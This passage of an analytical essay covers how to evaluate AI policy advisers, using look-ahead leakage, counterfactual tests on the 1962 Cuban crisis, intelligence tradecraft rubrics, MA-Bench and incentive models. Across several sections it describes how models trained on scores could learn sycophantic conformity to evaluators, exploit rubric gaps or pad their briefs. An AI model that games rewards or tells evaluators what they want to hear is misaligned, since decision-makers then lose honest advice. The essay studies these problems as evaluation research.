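Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on obvious findings but by only 13.8 points on counterintuitive ones. The paper concludes that reasoning only partly overcomes the models' initial tendency to give the intuitive answer.

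That may be right, but the form of the question could explain some of the errors. Because the question is about a world *without* the policy, the correct answer is the opposite of the policy's effect. If fines increased lateness, for example, the correct answer is "decrease". A model that has learned this finding may still give the policy's effect if it answers immediately. This would help explain why the models did so badly on obvious findings and why working through the steps helped so much.

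The other 14 were yes-or-no questions, and the models got 98.7% of them right. But the correct answer to all 14 was "no", so answering "no" every time would have scored 100%.

The models could also have read the results during training. He deliberately chose prominent studies, published between 1990 and 2020, that were likely to be in the training data. He argues that the models weren't just recalling them, because accuracy was unrelated to how often a study had been cited. The day-care study is one of the most cited in behavioural economics, yet the models were right about it only 39% of the time. But a real relationship would be easy to miss with only 40 cases. A model can also recall a finding correctly and still reverse the answer. On the counterintuitive findings in the 26-question set, GPT-5.2 was right 94.5% of the time and GPT-4.1 was right 43.2% of the time, but this test can't distinguish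 better reasoning from better recall. Studies whose results appeared after a model was trained would make a fairer test.

Even then, the answer key would consist of estimates. The models scored worst, at 38%, on whether laws allowing people to carry concealed guns increase violent crime, a question He acknowledges is still in dispute. Training a model on such a key would teach it to agree with the studies the evaluator trusts most.

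### What an audit can correct

An audit can justify adjusting a whole class of estimates. If an agency's forecasts of lives saved by its vehicle-safety rules have averaged twice the later figures, the agency could sensibly halve the forecast for the next such rule it plans to adopt. It could adjust an AI system's forecasts in the same way, as long as it is still using that model when the results arrive.

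The adjustment may still be wrong for an individual rule. In OMB's list, the American road-safety agency overestimated the benefits of an extra brake light by a factor of eight. But it underestimated the benefits of reflective tape on heavy trucks by a factor of two to three, so halving that estimate would have made it less accurate.

A large forecasting error also doesn't necessarily mean the recommendation was bad. The same agency overstated how many lives air bags would save by a factor of three or more, yet a later analysis found that they were still a relatively good investment. OMB's figures typically compare a rule with doing nothing. If officials had chosen air bags over some other safety device, an audit of air bags could confirm they were worth the money without showing whether the other device would have saved more lives.

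## Testing advice on past decisions and counterfactual history

Most foreign policy decisions don't come with numerical forecasts that anyone could check, but many have left detailed records. An evaluator can give those records to an AI adviser and ask what it would have recommended.

Such a test needs a *past decision point*, meaning the record as it stood on a given day, the options then open and the choice that followed. On 16 October 1962, for example, President Kennedy learned that American spy planes had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. His advisers mainly debated that week whether to blockade the island or bomb the sites. Kennedy settled on a blockade that weekend, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

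If the evaluator sets the date at the morning of 20 October, the file can include the photographs, the intelligence estimates and notes of the week's meetings. It must leave out Khrushchev's retreat and facts that Washington learned only later, such as that the Soviet Union had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons in Cuba and more than 40,000 troops there, several times the American estimate.

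The evaluator can then score three things:

- Facts noticed: does the adviser see that the military couldn't promise to destroy every missile?
- Options found: does it suggest anything else, such as trading the missiles for American ones in Turkey, which Kennedy secretly agreed to remove?
- Forecasts of the path taken: if Kennedy orders a blockade, how likely are the missiles to leave Cuba by the end of the year?

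None of these scores shows whether an air strike would have turned out better.

### Rules for imagining the other path

Historians who still want to discuss the air strike have to rely on argument. *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (Tetlock and Belkin, 1996) proposes six criteria for judging such arguments.

| Criterion | What it requires | Applied to an air strike in October 1962 |
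|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Specify what changes and which result is in question | Kennedy bombs the missile sites on 22 October but doesn't invade. Are Soviet and American forces fighting outside Cuba a month later? |
| Logical consistency | The assumptions must fit the change and one another | "Khrushchev would have trusted so cautious a president to stop there" fits badly with a president who has just bombed Soviet troops |
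| Historical consistency | Alter as few established facts as possible | Kennedy favoured a strike on 16 October, so he only has to keep to his first opinion |
| Theoretical consistency | Fit well-established theory | Leaders find it hard to ignore an attack that kills their soldiers, so a forecast of no Soviet response needs a reason |
| Statistical consistency | Fit known frequencies | Air raids seldom destroy every hidden or movable target, so the argument can't assume that this one would |
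| Projectability | The assumptions must imply something testable about other cases | If Khrushchev always gave way to force, he should have done so over Berlin in 1961 |

Logical consistency is the hardest of these to apply. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones*, discusses the example of economic historian Robert Fogel's claim that the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly without railways. One argument for the claim was that Americans would then have invented the car sooner. Jon Elster objected that a theory of invention that predicts cars 50 years early should also predict railways.

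Virmajoki thinks the criterion can be too strict, because we can ask what would follow from a change without explaining how the change came about. This suits the evaluation of advice, where we want to know what would have happened if the same president had accepted a different recommendation.

The criteria rule out careless arguments, but two incompatible arguments can still meet them. One historian may argue that Khrushchev would have accepted the loss because the United States had far more nuclear weapons, while another may argue that he would have felt compelled to hit back at the American missiles in Turkey. Virmajoki quotes Tetlock and Belkin's worry that each school of thought can produce its favourite counterfactuals. He is less troubled by this and suggests mapping the histories that different theories allow. An evaluator could give an adviser credit for describing both Soviet responses,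 without claiming to know which would have occurred.

### Historians as graders

*Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001) studied how professional observers of world politics react to claims that history nearly went another way. A *covering law* is a general rule meant to explain many events, such as "nuclear weapons keep great powers from fighting each other". Experts who were strongly committed to such a law and liked settled explanations were more likely to reject the idea that an outcome they had already explained could easily have been different.

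Tetlock and Lebow also had experts judge how likely other endings had been, in experiments that included one about the missile crisis. The experts gave these endings a higher total probability when they considered them in separate groups than all together. For example, an expert might give peace an 80% chance and war 20%. Asked about each kind of war separately, the same expert might give 15% to fighting confined to Cuba, 12% to conventional fighting that spreads to Europe and 8% to nuclear war, which makes 35%. Breaking up the alternatives can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, but at least some of the increase must be a mistake, because peace and war now add up to 115%.

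Both findings add to the problem of hindsight bias when an evaluator asks historians to grade AI advice. Suppose an AI adviser warns that an air strike has a 40% chance of starting a wider war. A historian who believes firmly in nuclear deterrence may call this alarmist, while one who thinks the world was lucky to avoid nuclear war in 1962 may praise it. The adviser could also persuade either historian by listing six ways the strike might go wrong. A model trained on these grades might learn to list disasters for whichever option it opposes.

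The evaluator can reduce these problems by choosing historians who hold different theories and having each write down their own probabilities before reading the advice. To make the grades more consistent, the historians should use the same list of possible outcomes for each option, with probabilities that add up to 100%.

### A model that already knows the ending

An AI adviser's training data usually includes a great deal about the Cuban missile crisis. If the adviser recommends a blockade, it may be doing so because that data shows the blockade ended without a war. This problem is called *look-ahead leakage*, and it means a past case is not a valid test of a model's advice if the training data included the outcome.

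*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) checks whether a model's stock predictions draw on knowledge of what happened later. In July 2020, Kodak's share price tripled on news of a loan to make drug ingredients, and a model that predicts a rise from that news may be recalling the actual rise. In the check, the model is given only the firm and the date and asked which way the price went. A model that hasn't seen the coverage should decline to answer.

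The obvious remedy is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, using facts, such as who was president, and events that depended on something that happened after the cutoff. For example, they told a model to pretend its cutoff was 2018 and asked when the Tokyo Olympics would take place. The right answer is 2020, because nobody in 2018 knew that a pandemic would delay them until 2021. The table gives the share of questions on which the instruction changed the model's answer.

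| Model | Facts asked directly | Events affected by something later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.6% | 15.2% |
| OpenAI o3 | 89.9% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.1% | 72.3% |

Advice on the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is more like the Olympics question, because a model's knowledge of how the crisis ended can influence its recommendation even when nobody asks about the ending. The last two models, which reason at length before answering, did much better on the Olympics question. But a model can get that question right by working out what an uninformed person would say, and a crisis has no such standard answer.

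In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) improved on the plain instruction by having the model first restate its cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates. On a filtered set of the same indirect questions, this raised GPT-4o's share of correct answers from 50.5% to 66.4%. Telling it instead to think step by step cut the share to 25.1%. In another test, on 900 historical events, even with the best prompt Llama 3.3 still said about one time in ten that an event after its pretended cutoff had already happened.

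Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. Some questions were settled before any model's training data ended, and the rest after every model's had ended. If the instruction worked, the models would do equally well on both sets. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the sets overall, and 33% for politics and geopolitics.

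The later questions may also have been harder. To check, Li and colleagues compared two models on questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better), while GPT-5.1, whose data ended that September, scored 0.204. GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions about events after both models' training data ended, so leakage is the more likely explanation for most of that difference.

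Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably catch this. When the models had to explain their forecasts, over 98% of the explanations mentioned nothing from after the cutoff. Yet the gap remained, and was larger for models trained to reason at length (0.097) than for the others (0.067).

### Models that have never read the ending

A more thorough remedy is to train a model only on text from before the decision. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes such models for nineteenth-century Polish, points out that they have no later knowledge to suppress.

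Models trained only on old text are also much weaker than current models. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on English text from 1700 to 1913. It answered 43.3% of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 77.4% for Qwen3-4B, a modern model about half its size. Part of the gap may come from the questions' modern language and content, but old text is also scarce. The researchers had 54 billion *tokens* (words or parts of words). A common rule of thumb is 20 training tokens for each of a model's *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. By that rule, a model with 100 billion parameters would need 2 trillion tokens, 37 times as many as the researchers had.

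Some later knowledge can still enter the training data through library stamps, editors' notes or wrongly dated documents. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie-1930, a larger model with a cutoff of 1930, correctly identified who was American president in 1936. Talkie-1930 also does poorly on questions about the past. Its chat version scored 22.6 on the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), compared with 94.4 for the modern model Kimi K3.

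For October 1962, the closest match that Luo and colleagues mention is a family of models with cutoffs between 1900 and 1963. But these have only 110 million parameters and were designed to analyse text, not to write a memo to a president. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) found that its own dated models of the same type beat the 1963 version on every language task tested.

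Dated models that can follow instructions exist for more recent years. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes a family with one version for each year from 1999. It tested for leakage by asking the models to name the winners of presidential elections. The 1999 version did not correctly name the winner of any of the five later elections.

Even testing a model with no training text from after its 1962 cutoff would reveal little about the model that a cabinet plans to consult. Dated models are more useful for measuring how much leakage inflates a score, because researchers can compare versions trained with and without the later text. *DatedGPT* (2026) made this comparison for stock trading. When the training data included later text, return relative to risk rose from 3.20 to 3.65 for the paper's own model and from 0.86 to 1.46 for another model. *Reading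 or Remembering?* (2026) uses yearly versions to measure the same problem with documents from the committee that sets American interest rates. That committee may be a better subject than the missile crisis, because it faces a similar decision several times a year and keeps detailed records.

### Disguised, recent and sealed cases

Evaluators can also disguise the case. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) uses scenarios about "Actor A" and "Actor B", which researchers can replace with different countries. The benchmark measures which policies models prefer, so it doesn't show whether anonymous names would prevent leakage. They probably wouldn't in the missile crisis, since a superpower that finds its rival's missiles on a nearby island is easy to recognise. The evaluator could move the missiles further away or make them less powerful, but then an air strike might be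 less tempting or less dangerous, and the historical record would no longer apply.

Evaluators can avoid both problems by using decisions made after the model's training data ended, provided that the model can't search the web. But there are few such decisions, especially for the newest models. If a model's data ends in January and an evaluator tests it in October, the evaluator has only nine months of decisions to use, and most of their consequences are still to come. To compare several models, the evaluator can use only decisions made after the latest model's cutoff. The official cutoff may also be wrong, as Luo and colleagues note.

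Evaluators can use sealed archives to test a model on older decisions whose results are known. A company could test a model on its files about a product it launched ten years ago, as long as neither the files nor the results ever became public. A sealed file about a famous crisis is less useful because the model's training data already includes the outcome. The archive's owner also decides which cases to release, and may hold back the embarrassing ones. Each case is usable only until its details get into training data, so the evaluator would have to run the model on the owner's computers and publish only the scores.

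### Is agreement with history a fair score?

Once the evaluator has removed the leakage, the simplest way to grade the model's recommendation is to check whether it matches the leaders' choice. The best argument for this score is that those leaders often knew more than any file contains. Kennedy, for example, had met Khrushchev and could draw on a week of argument among experienced people. An adviser who regularly disagrees with capable leaders is probably missing something. The score also doesn't depend on anyone's theory of deterrence.

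The best argument against it is that it sets the leaders' own mistakes as the standard. Suppose leaders choose the better of two options 70% of the time. If an adviser picks the better option with probability *r*, and its errors are unrelated to theirs, it agrees with them in a share of cases equal to

0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *r*) = 0.3 + 0.4*r*

If leaders choose correctly between two options 70% of the time, an adviser who is always right agrees with them 70% of the time and one who flips a coin agrees 50% of the time, so the rate of agreement gives some information about the quality of the advice. If leaders are right only half the time, both advisers agree with them equally often. An adviser who copies the leaders, including their mistakes, agrees 100% of the time, so a developer who rewarded agreement would train the model to copy them.

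Historians' verdicts can correct some of the leaders' mistakes, because historians have had decades to argue and have seen records from both sides. For example, the discovery of the Soviet warheads in Cuba makes an air strike look far more dangerous than it did to Kennedy. But an adviser who didn't know about the warheads shouldn't be graded down for underestimating that danger. Historians have also never seen the result of a strike, and developers train models on books that contain their verdicts.

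It is therefore reasonable to treat an adviser's disagreement with either the leaders or the historians as a warning sign, but agreement with them is a poor training reward. When an adviser disagrees with both, the evaluator can ask historians which facts in the file of 20 October the adviser overlooked or misread. They can answer this from the documents, without deciding how Khrushchev would have responded to the bombing.

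## Expert review of the reasoning behind advice

Asking historians which facts an adviser overlooked is one form of *process-based evaluation*, in which reviewers ignore the result and grade the reasoning: where the information came from, what the adviser assumed, which alternatives it considered and how much uncertainty it expressed. They can do this as soon as the advice arrives, before any result can influence them. In the earlier example of 100 governments that imposed sanctions on good evidence, the 30 that were unlucky would get the same grade as the 70 that succeeded.

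The case for relying on such grades has three premises, which Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman set out in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (2018) for American intelligence reports:

1. Different reviewers apply the standards in the same way.
2. The standards capture the main elements of good reasoning.
3. Good reasoning leads to more accurate judgements.

For advice, more accurate judgements must also lead to better decisions.

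### The American intelligence standards

American intelligence agencies failed to foresee the attacks of September 11, 2001, and in October 2002 they misjudged Iraq's weapons programmes in an official estimate. Congress responded in 2004 with a law that called for common standards of analysis. The new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued them in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The revised directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), includes nine "tradecraft" standards. The examples below apply them to a report on whether sanctions would stop a neighbour's missile tests.

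| Standard | What a reviewer might look for |
|---|---|
| Describe the quality of the sources | How far to trust the figures for the neighbour's currency reserves |
| Express and explain uncertainty | The probability that the tests stop, and the reasons for doubt |
| Separate information from assumptions and judgements | A clear label on the assumption that other countries will join in |
| Analyse alternatives | Other explanations for the tests, such as a power struggle at home |
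| Show relevance and implications | What a halt in testing would mean for the cabinet's other plans |
| Argue clearly and logically | A main conclusion that follows from the evidence |
| Explain changes of judgement | Why last year's report gave a different probability |
| Make accurate judgements | A definite forecast, even on a hard question |
| Use visual information where appropriate | A chart of trade before and after earlier sanctions |

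The directive also requires analysts to use probability words with fixed meanings, such as 55–80% for "likely" and 20–45% for "unlikely", so an evaluator can later check the forecasts against events.

These standards are for assessments, and ODNI forbids analysts from shaping an assessment to promote a policy. An evaluator who applies the standards to an AI adviser's recommendation must therefore also grade the reasoning that leads from the assessment to the recommended choice.

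### How far reviewers agree

In an experiment at the University of Melbourne, 15 people graded the same 64 reports using a slightly simplified version of ODNI's own rubric. They first spent two hours practising and agreeing on how to interpret it. The researchers then measured *inter-rater reliability*, how far separate evaluators give the same work the same score, with a statistic called the *intraclass correlation*. If *R* is the variance in scores due to real differences between reports and *E* is the variance due to the raters, the reliability of an average of *k* raters' scores is

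*R*/(*R* + *E*/*k*)

Suppose *R* is 37 and *E* is 63. One rater then has a reliability of 0.37. Averaging three raters cuts their part of the variance to 21 and raises reliability to 37/58, or 0.64. The experiment's actual figures were close to this pattern:

| Raters averaged | Reliability | How often two such panels would agree on the better of two reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 62% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 71% |
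| 15 | 0.90 | 85% |

The last column is a calculation that assumes normally distributed scores and equally strict raters. Panels that scored at random would agree 50% of the time, so a single reviewer's grade is only slightly better than chance for choosing between two reports.

Improving the rubric can raise reliability about as much as adding raters. When the researchers dropped the criterion on visual information, the reliability of three raters rose from 0.61 to 0.76, almost the same as that of six raters using the full rubric.

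The raters were humanities graduates, many still working on doctorates, who had experience of marking essays but not of intelligence work. Professional reviewers might agree with each other more. However, the reports dealt with hypothetical problems that came with all the necessary information, and real problems are harder to judge. Averaging also can't correct a bias that all the raters share, such as a preference for confident prose.

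Practice may help raters agree. Marcoci and colleagues had 41 postgraduate students use the rubric without training, and the reliability of three raters was 0.29. In a second experiment, other students first spent 45 minutes discussing a sample report, and reliability was 0.61. But the 95% confidence intervals are very wide (−0.33 to 0.65 and −0.10 to 0.89). For the second experiment, the researchers also chose the reports with the lowest reliability in the first, so some improvement was likely even without practice.

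Reliability also depends on how evaluators combine the criteria. When Marcoci and colleagues gave evidence and reasoning more weight than communication, the untrained students' reliability fell to about zero.

### Whether the standards capture sound reasoning

Marcoci and colleagues checked the rubric by comparing the students' scores with ratings of the reasoning by experts who knew the problems well. The correlation was 0.29 for untrained students and 0.61 for those who had practised. This suggests that people who have learned to use the rubric can recognise much of what experts value. However, both measures are opinions about reasoning, and the experts belonged to the team that had written the reports.

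The Melbourne raters were less satisfied with the standards. In a discussion afterwards, they complained that they had to give marks for a feature even when it was done badly. One said a report could score highly for its clear message without answering the question. Another pointed out that an author who explained a probability wrongly lost more marks than one who didn't explain it at all. These flaws in the standards matter more when a language model writes the report, because it can add headings, source notes and caveats with almost no effort.

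ODNI also requires analysts to use techniques that reveal and reduce bias. Many agencies rely on *structured analytic techniques*, which are set procedures for writing down an analyst's reasoning so that others can check it. In the *analysis of competing hypotheses*, for example, an analyst lists the possible explanations, marks the evidence that conflicts with each one, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it.

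There is little evidence that these techniques work. Marcoci and colleagues cite a review of 12 of them by Coulthart, who found studies of only six, credible research on three, and consistent success for one. They also cite Chang and colleagues, who argue that a technique that reduces overconfidence may cause underconfidence, and that splitting a judgement into steps creates more chances for error. If a conclusion depends on five independent steps and the analyst gets each one right 90% of the time, all five will be right only 59% of the time. A reviewer who gives marks for using a technique may therefore be rewarding extra work that doesn't improve the judgement.

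### Whether sound reasoning leads to better decisions

Marcoci and colleagues didn't test whether reports that meet the standards are more accurate, and they found little published evidence on the question. They quote the psychologists Tetlock and Mellers, who say the intelligence agencies have made "a massive institutional bet" that such reports are more accurate.

An agency could test whether reports with higher-rated reasoning also make more accurate forecasts. It could take several hundred old reports that contain probabilities, have reviewers who don't know the outcomes grade the reasoning, and compare the forecasts in the high-scoring and low-scoring reports with what happened. It would need to analyze easy and hard questions separately, since analysts may write tidier reports on easy questions and also get more of them right. Even then, it could check only the forecasts for options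 that governments chose.

The audit of business advice at Intuit tentatively suggests that rubric scores may be only loosely connected to results. Across the six advisers, the rank correlation between the model judge's scores and the estimated gains in profit growth is about 0.26, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Six advisers are too few to distinguish this from no relationship, and the rubric was quite different from ODNI's.

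Good analysis can't improve a decision that leaders have already made. Before the invasion of Iraq, an American official who had met an important source, code-named Curve Ball, warned the CIA that the source might not be credible. According to Marcoci and colleagues, a CIA manager replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say". A reviewer could have given the warning full marks for its treatment of sources, even though it would not have changed the decision.

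### Grading military planning by AI

In a more recent test, *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), a language model grades other models' reasoning in *mission analysis*, the stage of American military planning at which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers.

Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each presented in 10 to 12 documents such as intelligence summaries, orders and legal annexes. In one, the president has declared a no-fly zone off Cuba to protect civilians and has also asked for plans for regime change, and the staff must keep the two tasks separate. Some reports are unconfirmed and some figures conflict. The model under test reads the documents and writes a brief of up to 3,000 words.

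The experts also wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail items, between 74 and 170 per crisis. Of these, 1,100 are requirements that a good brief should meet, worth 9, 5 or 2 points depending on their importance. The other 157 are specific mistakes, such as treating a moderately confident assessment as confirmed fact, which cost 5 or 9 points. The score is

*S* = (points for requirements met − points for mistakes made) / (points for all requirements)

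Suppose a rubric has three requirements worth 9, 5 and 2 points and deducts 9 points for a particular mistake. A brief that meets the two larger requirements and avoids the mistake scores 14/16, or 0.875. A brief that meets all three requirements but makes the mistake scores 7/16, or 0.44.

#### Does the model grade like a planner?

The main judge was GPT-5.6, which saw the brief and the rubric but not the documents. To check its grading, four qualified military planners graded 190 items across ten briefs. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when graders always agree, was 0.42 among the planners and 0.41 with the model added as a fifth grader.

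Most of the planners gave the same verdict on 164 of the items, and the model agreed with 78% of those verdicts. The majority of planners judged that 66% of these items failed, and the model judged that 57% did, so they would have agreed on about 52% by chance (0.66 × 0.57 + 0.34 × 0.43). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.78 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.54.

The model thus agrees with planners only moderately, about as well as they agree with one another. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also used these 190 verdicts to choose the judge and its instructions, so it may agree with planners somewhat less on new briefs. Two other judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, ranked the briefs' authors in nearly the same order, and no judge noticeably favoured models from its own company.

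The grading of mistakes is less reliable. On 22 items about the most serious mistakes, the model's verdicts imply that the briefs made the mistake 45% of the time, while the planners' verdicts imply 9%. The wording may have confused the graders, because a "pass" meant that the brief had made the mistake. The researchers later corrected 13 items that were worded the wrong way round.

#### What the models missed

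Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored highest of the 20 models, with 62% of the items right and a weighted score of 0.574. Grok 4.6 and Claude Opus 5 came next, with weighted scores of 0.540 and 0.514, but with only ten crises these differences are too small to establish which model is best.

The models did worse when they had to work out the answer themselves. Across the 16 models in the main comparison, the results for requirements were:

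| Where the answer comes from | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Stated in one document | 58% |
| Combined from several facts | 49% |
| Inferred, because no document states it | 33% |

In the Cuban crisis, for example, Claude Opus 5 listed the regime's weaknesses in one section and called for publishing evidence of killings in another. It never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime, though that explanation was one of the most important requirements.

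The models were best at stating what the orders required or prohibited (72%) and worst at identifying what the commander needed to find out before deciding (31%). The second skill may be more useful in an adviser, because a commander can read the orders without help.

The researchers sorted the failed requirements by searching for keywords in the judge's explanations. About 60% were outright omissions, 8% were incomplete, and fewer than 2% were incorrect or unsupported. Another 28% didn't fit any category. The high share of omissions partly reflects the design, since a brief usually fails a requirement by leaving something out. The models made 27% of the specific mistakes listed in the rubric, or about four per brief. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest mistakes but came fifth in the overall score. A commander who worries more about false statements than omissions might reasonably prefer it to the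 model with the highest overall score.

Without the word limit, the average score rose by 0.098, and the correlation between the average length of a model's briefs and its score rose from 0.26 to 0.70. A developer who trained a model on scores given without the limit would probably get much longer briefs, whether or not a busy commander could use them.

#### What a score of 62% means

Nobody knows how well human staff would do on this test, so a score of 62% could be well below an experienced team's or above it. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had planners grade briefs but not write any, because a planning team would need a week or more to write each one.

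The standard is American military doctrine and the documents in each crisis. This gives graders something definite to check, but a model can lose marks for departing from doctrine when doctrine is wrong for the situation. The researchers say experts would have to read the documents and rate whole briefs to show whether a higher score means a better analysis. Mission analysis also comes before the staff compares plans, so even a perfect brief wouldn't show that the model could choose between them.

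### Recommendations for public services

In *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*, Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2026) evaluate actual recommendations, though on a smaller scale. They collected 493 recommendations from 110 British and American reports on care homes, foster care and child protection. They then gave language models the evidence behind each recommendation and asked the models to write their own.

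Subject experts rated a random sample of 240 recommendations. Those GPT-4o wrote without an example to follow averaged almost 2.9 out of 3 for coherence and slightly less for relevance to the evidence. But the experts considered only about 60% of them actionable, so an agency could not put into practice some recommendations that made sense and fit the evidence.

The researchers also measured how closely the models' recommendations matched the human ones. GPT-4o scored lower on this, at about 2.5. The lower score is not clear evidence of a fault, because Edwards and colleagues say that human recommendations in this field can be biased and are often of poor quality. A model that wrote a better recommendation could lose marks for differing from the human one.

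Automatic grading did poorly here. None of the measures, which included grading by three language models, had a correlation above 0.5 with the experts' ratings. Two of the models also gave higher scores to their own recommendations. The models (GPT-4o, Command R+ and Llama 3) are now old, and newer ones may grade better, as the military briefs suggest. But the experts agreed relatively little with one another, which limits how well any grader could match them. Nobody checked whether children or care-home residents were better off where agencies followed similar advice.

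### Using a rubric as a training reward

A rubric that helps people compare reports may become less useful when a developer trains a model on its scores. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on rubrics for language models, including several ways the rubrics fail.

Many developers have a language model write the rubric as well as apply it. These rubrics tend to focus on surface features like format and length, and to miss requirements a person would take for granted, such as whether a task is feasible. In one set of difficult comparisons that Chen and colleagues describe, replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved the accuracy of model judges by 27% on average. In another test, GPT-4o chose the better answer 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% of the time with a model-written one.

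They also report a proof that, for any fixed list of criteria, the true standard of quality could be one that the scores don't predict at all. A rubric can still be useful if the true standard for a given task is close to its criteria. But making the list longer doesn't guarantee that it is, and for strategic advice developers can't observe the true standard to check. Some developers add new penalties during training when they notice a model exploiting a gap in the criteria, but this works only for tricks that they or their software can recognise.

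### Two good briefs with opposite advice

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cabinet asks two AI advisers whether to impose sanctions on a neighbour or open talks with it. Both conclude that the choice depends on whether the neighbour will run out of currency reserves within a year. Sanctions have an 80% chance of stopping its missile tests if it will and a 20% chance if it won't. Talks have a 50% chance either way.

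| | Brief A | Brief B |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence on reserves | Recent bank records from a source who may be biased | Reliable trade figures that are two years old |
| Chance that reserves run out | 70% | 30% |
| Chance that sanctions work | 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62% | 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38% |
| Chance that talks work | 50% | 50% |
| Recommendation | Sanctions | Talks |
| Reviewers' score | 20 out of 24 | 20 out of 24 |

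Both briefs describe the weakness in their evidence, state the assumption about reserves and explain what would change the conclusion. The reviewers are right to score them equally, but at least one of the recommendations is wrong. A higher score for one brief wouldn't show which recommendation is right, since its author might have explained a worse estimate more clearly.

The cabinet can still conclude from the score that both briefs are worth reading. A third brief that recommended sanctions without mentioning reserves would score lower, and the cabinet would have good reason to give it less weight, even though its recommendation might be right.

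The two good briefs also show the cabinet that it should find out whether the reserves will run out. If it thinks they are as likely to run out as to last, sanctions and talks each have a 50% chance of success. If its intelligence service can first establish which will happen, the cabinet can impose sanctions if the reserves will run out and open talks if they will last. Its chance of success is then 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50%, or 65%.

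Training a model on the reviewers' scores would reward both briefs equally, so the model would learn to explain its assumptions but not to estimate the reserves correctly. If the reviewers also gave slightly higher marks to briefs that recommended the option they already favoured, the model could learn to recommend that option.

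## Advice that wins approval by matching what the evaluator believes

An adviser *conforms to the evaluator's prior* when its recommendations drift further towards the evaluator's existing preference than the evidence justifies, because agreement earns it a better score. The reviewers of the two briefs on sanctions and talks could encourage this without meaning to, and so could any user who rates a chatbot's answers.

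In a single answer, conformity can be hard to tell apart from flattery, honest agreement or a taste for fashionable ideas. The differences appear when the same adviser faces evaluators with opposite views. Suppose the file on a neighbour's missile tests favours talks:

| Adviser | If the cabinet leans towards sanctions | If the cabinet leans towards talks |
|---|---|---|
| Conforming | Sanctions | Talks |
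| Flattering | Talks, with praise for the cabinet's judgement | Talks, with the same praise |
| Honest | Talks, slightly less confidently | Talks, slightly more confidently |
| Following fashion | Whichever option is popular | The same popular option |

Sycophancy covers both conformity and flattery. An honest adviser's confidence changes on hearing the cabinet's view, because the cabinet may know something that isn't in the file. Kim and Ryu argue similarly in *Yes-Men and No-Men* that people who receive an instruction can't ignore the information it contains, even when their own evidence contradicts it. Kim and Ryu also describe the opposite temptation, to defy the instruction in order to look talented. Disagreement therefore doesn't prove that an adviser is independent.

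### How paying for agreement produces yes-men

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, explains why employees conform when managers evaluate them subjectively. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* illustrates the model with a manager who asks a worker to estimate a number, such as the value of a company she might buy. She will never learn the true value, so she pays him according to how close his report comes to her own rougher estimate.

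If the worker has no idea what the manager thinks, his best guess at her estimate is his own honest estimate, and the payment rewards careful work. Once he picks up hints about her view, he can earn more by moving his report towards it.

A simplified version shows how far he should go. The worker's estimate is *s*, with error variance *W*. The manager's estimate has error variance *M*. The worker also gets a hint, *h*, about the manager's estimate, with error variance *H*. If the errors are independent and he knows nothing else, the report that will come closest to her estimate on average is

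*r* = *s* + (*h* − *s*) × (*W* + *M*)/(*W* + *M* + *H*)

An honest worker would also move towards the hint, because the manager's view contains some information about the company. But he would use *W* instead of *W* + *M* in the numerator.

Suppose the worker values the company at 100 million and the hint suggests that the manager values it at 140 million. His typical error (the square root of the variance) is 10 million and hers is 20 million.

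| The worker's hint | Honest estimate | Report that pays best | Typical error of what the manager can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Vague (typical error 22) | 104 | 120 | 24 |
| Clear (typical error 10) | 107 | 133 | 51 |
| Exact | 108 | 140 | She recovers nothing |

The last column assumes that the manager knows how the worker shades his reports and corrects for it. She still can't recover his estimate exactly, because she doesn't know what hint he picked up about her view. Even when the hint is vague, the estimate she recovers is less accurate than her own. When the hint is exact, he just repeats her view.

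Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better without incentive pay, because workers then report honestly, even though they have less reason to work hard. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that an optimal contract can secure both effort and honest reports. Conformity is therefore avoidable, but a simple approval rating is very different from an optimal contract.

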